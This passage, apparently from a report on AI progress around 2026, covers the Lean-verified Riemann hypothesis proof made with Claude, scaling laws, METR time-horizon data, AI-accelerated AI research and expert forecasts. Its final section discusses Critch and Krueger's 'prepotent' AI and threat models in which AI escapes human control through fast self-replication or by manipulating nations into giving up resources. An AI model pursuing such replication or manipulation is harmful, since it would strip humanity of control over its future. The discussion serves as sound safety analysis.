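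A few things can still go wrong. Eight days before the announcement Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has led much of the work of putting mathematics into Lean, published four questions to ask about any such proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered each of them:

1. *Is the statement the right one?* Alpöge used the version already in Mathlib, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described more than a year earlier. In words, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. (The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have some value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point.)
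2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. *Does it prove that statement?* Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
4. *Could it exploit a bug in Lean?* The kernel has made mistakes before, so volunteers ran several other checkers, written in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound.

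A proof could also depend on an extra assumption, such as the hypothesis itself, but Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology confirmed that this one relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Xataka reports that he put the chance of something being wrong at "approximately zero". A mistake is therefore less likely here than in most published mathematics, where a few referees check the argument and can miss an error.

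But the check doesn't show why the theorem is true, which ideas were new or who had them. Few people understand the argument yet. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has outlined it in 15 steps, and two expositions run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. AI did much of the work on both expositions. As of 1 December, no independent mathematician had reviewed the whole argument.

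The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as "Unsolved" on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The listing reflects the prize rules more than any doubt about the proof. A solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it.

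The size of the code is also a poor measure of how original the argument is. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that the final argument needs only 6.6% of the code, and that most of the rest builds tools, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a readable version of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. An ordinary computer can check the compact version in an hour or two, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful server. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge wrote in his note that a draft in ordinary prose came to more than 250,000 pages, but later said this was a joke.

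Claude had already written Lean on this scale without discovering anything. Its agents wrote 13 million lines in eleven days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to do the same job, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. If Claude contributed something original to the Riemann proof, that contribution must be in the ideas behind the code.

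### Who had the ideas?

The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler problem, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov constructs a polynomial that is not zero everywhere but has a zero repeated m times at each solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so there are at most D/m solutions. For example, if the degree is 1,000 and the zero at each solution is repeated ten times, there are at most 100 solutions.

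To show that a polynomial vanishes several times over at a point, one shows that its derivatives are zero there too. This method fails for the original Riemann hypothesis because whole numbers don't have derivatives. Alpöge's proof replaces repeated differentiation with a chain of transformations called theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. According to Rubinstein's explanation, reported by Root.cz, the proof constructs objects that must be divisible by a large number and yet can't be very large themselves. Similarly, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 but smaller than 1,000 has to be zero.

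*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes at length a note from Alpöge that gives some idea of who did what. Alpöge writes that he had Claude and himself try to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and that he guided the two of them to "the right situation analogous to that toy setting". From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced me". His main example is that, for a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed √X theta lifts in a row, or a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expects this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and says there were tens of such moments.

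The work also started from other people's results. HeadTopics dates it from 6 October. According to thezvi, Alpöge's timeline begins that day with an announcement by OpenAI about Stepanov's method. He reached the main breakthrough on 15 November and the generalised hypothesis a day later. The generalised hypothesis covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe, for example, how many primes end in 7.

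By Alpöge's account, a human expert chose the approach and Claude found many of the decisive steps. The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a newspaper report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces. But Alpöge admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He based his description of them on a machine-written summary and warns that it "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

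Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story. Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* reports that the company made its stock market debut the day before the announcement, after raising about $81 billion. Alpöge calls the timing "horrible" and says that the cynical explanation for it is false. The company's interest is a reason for caution about how much credit Claude deserves, because that rests on an employee's word, but it doesn't weaken the Lean check, which anyone can repeat. The complete record of the conversations, including the suggestions that led nowhere, would be much better evidence of Claude's contribution.

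Claude could also have taken the argument from someone else, but an unfinished proof of about 900 pages by Alessandro Masullo takes a completely different approach from Claude's, according to Masullo's former supervisor, Brian Conrad. Masullo, who says he worked on the problem for twelve years without AI, had shown his proof to colleagues months before Ravi Vakil of Stanford University made it public on the same day as Alpöge's. Conrad also finds it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge released a proof he did not fully understand, but that criticism concerns how to do mathematics, not whether the proof is right.

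### A year of mathematical results

The Riemann proof is the most famous of a long series of results from 2026, though the evidence for the others varies. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch corrected and shortened the set between those dates, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of a rise that large. The problems have known answers that a program can check, so a high score shows that a model can solve very hard problems, but not that it can discover anything.

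In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) quotes a description of this as the first prominent open problem that AI had solved autonomously. Mathematicians checked the argument and rewrote it more clearly. In August OpenAI released ten more results, with Lean proofs, from a version of GPT-6 Astra. Finding them would have cost customers about $2,000 in computation, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi).

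Anthropic's result on the zeros of the zeta function also dates from August. Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis* describes it as a breakthrough that came out of an attempt to settle the hypothesis. The paper, Claude (2026), lists the model as its author and credits it with both the argument and its verification. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, while Ralph Furman and Alpöge studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it. An appendix covers formal and symbolic checks, but the model that found the argument also ran these checks, so they provide less assurance than those that outsiders ran in November.

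OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, from September, is still in dispute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem asks, roughly, whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The proof passed tests by checkers that members of the Lean community had written themselves, according to Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. But mathematicians disagree about whether OpenAI proved what the prize problem asks for, and a proof checker can't settle that. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on 20 November.

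The least certain results are in the collection of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October. (Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, counts 719.) Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that those without could contain errors, so they can't all be counted as established theorems.

### Original thought or search?

One reading of this record is that current methods can now produce original ideas. The other is that they search through many possibilities in a field where a computer can check which ones work. On the second reading, the models need the checker to make up for poor judgement, and their success in mathematics is weak evidence of what they can do elsewhere.

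The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* applies a version of the second argument to the Erdős result. OpenAI had probably tried its model on many of Erdős's open problems until it solved one, and that problem may have been unusually easy for a machine. A mathematician later got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result, which suggests that the new model was not much of an advance. Showing that a model has become more capable requires controls, such as giving earlier models the same problem and the same amount of help. OpenAI also acknowledged in August that it had tried other major problems without success, so the published results don't show how often the models fail.

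This explanation fits the Riemann hypothesis less well. As thezvi points out, people had named it in advance as the result to watch for, rather than choosing it after a machine had solved it. It was also not an obviously easy target. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said 35 days before the announcement that it needed something beyond current AI, and suggested 2050 as a possible date.

Search alone can't explain the proof either. Even if each line of the compact proof had only two options, there would be about 10²²⁸⁷⁸ possible proofs of that length, and no computer could try more than a negligible fraction of them. A system that succeeds must be very good at choosing what to try, which is much of what people mean by mathematical intuition. Lean could confirm that a chain of √X theta lifts worked once Claude had written out the details, but it could not have shown beforehand that the chain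 was worth trying.

The objection about recombination depends on what counts as recombining. The proof uses old materials, including elliptic curves and theta functions, but no one had combined them in this way. Tao told an interviewer in March that mathematicians prize problems like this partly because they expect a solution to need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. Much of the best human work consists of such connections. Unless Alpöge has greatly exaggerated Claude's part, the proof refutes the objection that language models can only repeat or slightly vary what they have read. The objection that they build on existing ideas is true, but it also applies to mathematicians.

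The search reading is still right that a checker helps greatly, both in training and in catching mistakes before they spread. Without one, errors get through even in mathematics. skybrian, a link blog, quotes a mathematician who read an AI-written argument without noticing that it described a standard construction incorrectly. A second AI system found the error by proving that the argument failed. When someone later sent him a 12-page document containing another machine-made counterexample, he refused to read it until it was in Lean.

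Outside mathematics and code, there is often no checker like Lean. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models which can solve the hardest mathematical problems will still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Results on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects, give this some support. The best score was only 15.8% in July 2026, when models were already solving open problems in mathematics. The comparison is imperfect, because the projects test competence with professional software more than originality, and stronger models have come out since.

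A better test would require new ideas in a field where evaluation is slow or depends on judgement. Models and experienced biologists could each propose experiments, and other researchers could run them without knowing who proposed which. A similar test could compare models' and historians' explanations of a newly opened archive. If the models' proposals turned out as well as the experts', the search reading would be very hard to defend, because no checker would have guided them. If the same models proved theorems but made dull or wrong proposals, their originality would seem to depend on having a checker.

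Mathematics could provide some of this evidence, because a proof checker can't test whether a question is worth asking. People posed the problems in all of the main results above, and Alpöge chose the approach that led to the Riemann proof. If a model proposed its own question and mathematicians were still working on it years later, the model would have done something Lean could not have helped it with.

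## Measured trends and expert forecasts

The Riemann proof shows what one model achieved with one mathematician's help. To judge where current methods are heading, researchers compare successive models, mostly on how well they predict text and how long a task they can complete. Prediction error follows a fairly exact mathematical law but is hard to relate to ability. Task length is easier to interpret, though much harder to measure.

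### How a scaling law works

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data or computation, as manishklach, in *Pretraining Scaling in Large Language Models*, recounts. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that combines parameters and data:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

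Here L is the model's average error per token on text it has not seen, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and B determine how much error comes from having too few parameters and too little data, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly each error shrinks as N and D grow. Hoffmann's group estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

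Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which takes about a hundred times the computation, the error falls to 1.81, halving the part that training can remove. Even an infinitely large model would only reach 1.85 on Chinchilla's data, because the last term would stay at 0.163.

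The constants are specific to a training method, and a better method changes them. Magic claims in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* to match four leading open models' error on unseen mathematics problems with between 15 and 127 times less computation. Nobody independent appears to have checked this, but even a much smaller gain would save a developer a great deal of money.

### From prediction error to ability

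The formula gives an average over all tokens, and an important ability may affect very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard calculation, and a new model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 99%. Its average error falls by only ln(99)/10,000, or about 0.0005, even though it has learned to calculate. A model could reduce its error by more than that by getting better at guessing which of two synonyms a writer will choose.

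In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gave outsiders an unusual chance to compare error with ability. It reports the pretraining error of the company's models on its internal code. The error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and 0.91 for GPT-4, which could reason usefully in writing. It was about 0.76 for the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was as uncertain about each token as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely options, compared with 2.1 for the newest of the three models.

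Pachocki wants companies to use this measure to agree on limits to development. He expects more "transformative capabilities" when the error reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He also accepts that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level. The measure is therefore a poor guide to whether the next model will reach human level, even if it strongly suggests that the model will be better.

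Kaplan, who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with figures that show how much the measure leaves out. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of pretraining error with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

| Model | Pretraining error | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
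| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 is far more capable because OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to reason. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on capability. Three versions of Claude Sonnet have almost identical prediction error, but their capability scores are 130, 133 and 140.

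In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the company's progress in that period must therefore have come from later training and from giving models time to reason. Prediction error began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. Toby Ord suspects that this pattern is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI did change how it divides text into tokens during the flat period, which affects an error averaged per token. Microsoft has since reported an error of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base on the same data with the same tokens, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol.

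This history is evidence against the strongest answer to the first question, that scaling alone is enough. If OpenAI had only made its pretraining runs bigger, it would have missed most of the gains between 2023 and 2025. The history also contradicts people who said pretraining was finished.

### Data, power and cost

In late 2024, many people doubted that larger training runs would keep producing much better models. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed by their largest runs. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that its cool reception reinforced the doubts.

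Price was part of the explanation. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its large Claude 3 Opus and $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did better on several benchmarks. A company can also use a large model to produce training data for a smaller one and sell only the smaller one. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, OpenAI concentrated on a smaller model for GPT-5 because it was short of time, and reinforcement learning and similar training need a lot of testing and good data. GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025), Bengio, Clare and Prunkl attributed most of the year's gains to better techniques rather than larger training runs.

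Data could still become a constraint. K2-Horizon's 15 trillion tokens already include a lot of synthetic text, and under the formula, cutting the data term by about half takes ten times as much data. Developers can repeat good data or have models write more, but neither is as valuable as the same amount of new text from people.

Power is easier to estimate. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Performing 10²⁶ operations in three months would take about 45 megawatts on chips like Nvidia's H100, assuming they run at 40% of their top speed and draw 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling. A run a hundred times larger would need 4.5 gigawatts over the same period, roughly the output of four or five big nuclear reactors. Better chips and methods would reduce this, so the power requirement is more a reason to expect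 slower growth in pretraining than a fixed limit.

METR, the organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data in 2026. It found no evidence that data, computing power or a lack of new methods would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. But METR is not confident about this, because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the study. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public version.

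### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR started measuring time horizons because ordinary tests stop being useful once models reach the top score. Researchers then write a harder test, but its results can't be compared directly with the old ones. METR used human working time as a common scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the three sets of tasks METR combined. The easiest set has 66 single steps that each take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. The hardest has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

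People with the right skills do the tasks, and METR records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and p the model's chance of success, the curve is

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)ᵏ,

where k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of 16 hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 16 hours. The model itself may finish much sooner.

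Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives most of the following series:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The last two figures are very uncertain. To make an estimate, METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and these models could do nearly all of them. Its range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the longest task took 30 hours, and METR regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with those tasks.

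METR released a new version with much longer tasks on 20 November 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who cites a report in The Information. The human times for the new tasks are partly estimates, so the top of the scale is less reliable than the bottom.

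Estimates of how fast the horizon doubles differ mainly because they cover different periods. METR's first paper found a doubling every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave 89 days for the period since 2024. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated 4 to 4.5 months in April, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November version. The difference matters a lot for forecasts because, over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3 and an 89-day one by 17. Going from 3.5 minutes to a 40-hour week between March 2023 and September 2026 takes about 9.4 doublings, or one every four and a half months.

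The November version also included tasks that require judgement, and models did much worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend line based on checkable tasks can't show when models will be good at this kind of work.

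### Reliability and real work

A 50% success rate is a low standard for most jobs. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Putting these figures into METR's curve gives k ≈ 0.58 and, by extrapolation, a 95% horizon of about two minutes. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus complains that METR has no data for 95% or 99% success rates, and says reliability is the main weakness of these systems.

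An AI agent's unreliability matters less when people can easily detect its failures. A programmer with good automatic tests can run the agent three times and keep a version that passes. But a manager who has to read every report closely to find mistakes gains little and may lose time.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task, the model doesn't have to deal with other agents, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences. He also objects that the people whose times set the scale were few and unrepresentative.

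In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside AI companies to calculate that, at 80% reliability, AI can do real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear instructions and broken tools. Naam finds that the task lengths other people have inferred from newer models' capability scores are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

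Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the problem, while an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for a tenfold difference would still leave the inferred horizons three or four times too long.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly between June and October. Success rates on longer tasks give a different impression. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the company's agents completed 23% of such tasks unaided in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, they went from 13% to 35%. Their October success rate on these longer tasks was higher than their March rate on tasks half as long, so the horizon at that level of reliability more than doubled in seven months. Performance on real work seems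 to be far behind performance on benchmarks but also improving, with high reliability improving most slowly. These rates are rough, because the mix of tasks that researchers give to agents may have changed.

### Can current methods find their own successors?

So far the first question has been about whether systems built by current methods can themselves reach human level. There is also an indirect route. Suppose LeCun is right and language models will never learn as a child does. They might still help people to discover a method that can. The argument needs three assumptions:

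1. A method that leads to human-level intelligence exists, and research can find it.
2. Current systems can do a large enough share of that research to speed it up substantially.
3. The speed-up is greater than the rate at which further discoveries become harder.

If all three assumptions hold, a limit on today's models would only delay human-level machines. The first is the least demanding reading of the original question, and few researchers reject it. Most of the evidence concerns the second.

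The most important evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's report of 5 November that the capability scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same.) Allowing for other kinds of uncertainty, METR thinks the true figure could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and it attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI.

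Anthropic said in August that its models were not yet producing two years' progress in one, a threshold at which it has promised extra precautions. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company invited METR to examine this claim. METR concluded that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR could include three newer, unreleased models, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

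Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found convincing. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that the score covers only well-specified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's research, but the estimate of how much relies on METR's judgement of secret data.

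Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR regards these informal polls as very weak evidence, but 12 and 1.9 are not necessarily inconsistent. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/s).

With f = 0.5 and s = 12, the factor is 1.85. Most of the remaining time would then be spent waiting for experiments to finish, and even infinitely fast AI could raise the factor only to 2 unless it took over more of the work.

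The evidence from code is similar. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used several economic models to infer that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. The estimate assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with it. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already called a fourfold gain across all of the employees' work very unlikely.

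Anthropic also rates how much of its research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Leading a task is also different from choosing a good one. According to Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

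OpenAI reports that its agents succeed at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 43% in building research infrastructure and only 25% in writing software to serve models to users. They also have trouble planning experiments and judging results. Median spending on coding agents reached $2,400 per researcher per day in October, so OpenAI evidently values the help highly, although heavy spending doesn't prove faster discovery.

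The closest test of whether AI can find a better way to train AI is METR's use of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR let six models work from an advanced version of the code with up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two were GPT-5.5, which made training about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5% faster. People spend very roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain, so $10,000 of human effort would have produced a gain of about 4%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable but that many were not very original. Stronger models have appeared since, and finding the last few percent in heavily optimised code may be a poor test of the ability to invent something new.

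Pachocki thinks the change could come suddenly. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before one model began solving them in quick succession, and he says that something similar could happen in pretraining research "as soon as 2027". Pretraining research resembles mathematics in that a program can score each new idea, in this case by measuring prediction error. But each idea also needs an experiment, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Computers also can't quickly score some of the abilities that models lack, such as learning continually over years of work. AI may therefore speed up the improvement of existing methods much more than the search for different ones.

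Research that has sped up also won't necessarily keep accelerating. Suppose each advance takes k times as much research as the one before and makes research m times as fast. Each advance then takes k/m times as long as the last. If k = 1.3 and m = 1.2, each takes 8% longer, even though AI keeps speeding up research. If m = 1.5, each takes 13% less time, and progress accelerates until it reaches some other limit. METR's result shows that research has sped up, but not whether m is larger than k, because one year of faster progress fits both cases.

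Even if language models never become as intelligent as people, they might help researchers build something that is. To rule that out, an argument against language models would also have to show that they can't help much with the research, but they already seem to at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What experts expect

Experts' answers depend heavily on the question. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society, surveyed researchers for its 2025 report on the future of the field, and 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about scaling, which corresponds to the strongest of the three readings, but people often quote the result as evidence that most experts don't expect AGI soon. A researcher who thought one small idea was missing could give the same answer as one who thought the whole approach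 was hopeless.

Demis Hassabis is closer to the first of these researchers. He gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing, and either way he expects to build on current systems rather than discard them.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI without specifying how it would be built. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), its panel of experts gave a median chance of 80% that most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) in 2047. These dates are late partly because the survey defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could match the average person across most tasks long before that.

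The surveys are compatible. Someone could doubt that scaling is enough, expect a couple of new ideas within a few years, and still expect AGI, as the institute defines it, to arrive in the 2040s. Neither survey covered the indirect route.

### How earlier forecasts fared

People who expected slow progress have made some large mistakes. As late as October 2026, Terence Tao thought the Riemann hypothesis was beyond current AI. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. METR's central estimate of the speedup is well above Greenblatt's range, though the lowest value METR considers plausible, 1.3, is at the top of that range. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially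 underestimating progress.

Simple extrapolation also underestimated progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour in February 2025. The next month, METR published a doubling time of seven months, which implied a horizon of about six hours for the best model of September 2026. If the November figure is right, GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours.

Optimists have missed by similar margins. Epoch AI recalls that many people expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023, but it came out in August 2025. Todd inferred an 80% time horizon of around six hours from Claude Mythos Preview's general capability score, while METR's chart shows about four. The most famous fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. By Naam's account, it projected that models would be completing software tasks of several months by now, and of more than a year by the end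 of 2027. METR's new measurements show about a week at 50% reliability, and Naam finds the scenario more than a hundred times too high for real research tasks at 80% reliability.

But thezvi considers the doubled pace at Anthropic several months ahead of the same scenario. If both are right, the scenario's forecasters expected AI to need much longer time horizons before it could speed up research this much. Many short tasks that people choose and check seem to have been enough. It is therefore risky to infer that AI is contributing little because its time horizon is short, or that it can work alone because research is faster.

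Pachocki's forecast will be easier to check than most. If AI produces a run of basic advances in pretraining in 2027, developers should need much less computation to reach a given prediction error, and other companies should be able to reproduce the gain. The advances will not have happened if the error falls only as fast as spending rises.

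## Whether dominance requires general intelligence

Forecasts of when AI will match people would also show roughly when people could start to lose control of humanity's future, if taking lasting control required a generally intelligent machine. If a simpler technology could do it, the forecasts would be a poor guide to when this could happen.

### A definition that leaves intelligence out

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call an AI technology prepotent if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat, which for now is the Earth, in a way that meets two conditions:

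1. *It is at least as impactful as humanity.* The change is at least as significant as everything people have done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
2. *It is unstoppable to humanity.* No group of people living at the time could reverse or stop the change, even if every member suddenly agreed that they should. Altering the form the change takes does not count as stopping it.

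Both conditions concern effects, so a prepotent technology doesn't need goals, an understanding of people or skill outside its own field. It doesn't have to be a single machine, because Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate. Thousands of simple programs could be prepotent together even if none was on its own. The definition covers only AI, but the same two conditions can also be applied to an organism or to a machine that makes no decisions.

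Critch and Krueger deliberately avoid starting from superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. A superintelligent machine might well be prepotent, but it would have many abilities that it didn't need for this. They look for smaller sets of abilities that could be enough, and suggest three:

- *Technological autonomy*, the ability to outdo the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals at independent research.
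- *Replication speed*, the ability to copy itself and use up the Earth's resources too quickly for people to intervene.
- *Social acumen*, the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually.

Technological autonomy is so broad that a system with it would be generally intelligent by most definitions. Social acumen is harder to classify. Critch and Krueger give the example of the Holocaust, which they attribute largely to Hitler's influence through language during a time of geopolitical unrest. The example shows how much power a person can gain through words, but Hitler and the people who carried out his orders all had human general intelligence, so it doesn't show that a system skilled only at persuasion could gain similar power.

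That leaves replication speed as the clearest way a technology could be powerful without general intelligence. Critch and Krueger compare a fast-replicating technology to a virus that kills a large organism as a side effect of copying itself. The virus only has to overwhelm or get around the immune system, which they describe as "a domain-specific problem". This shows that something without intelligence can destroy something that has it. Whether it could defeat humanity is less clear, because people can respond in ways an immune system can't, such as developing vaccines and closing airports.

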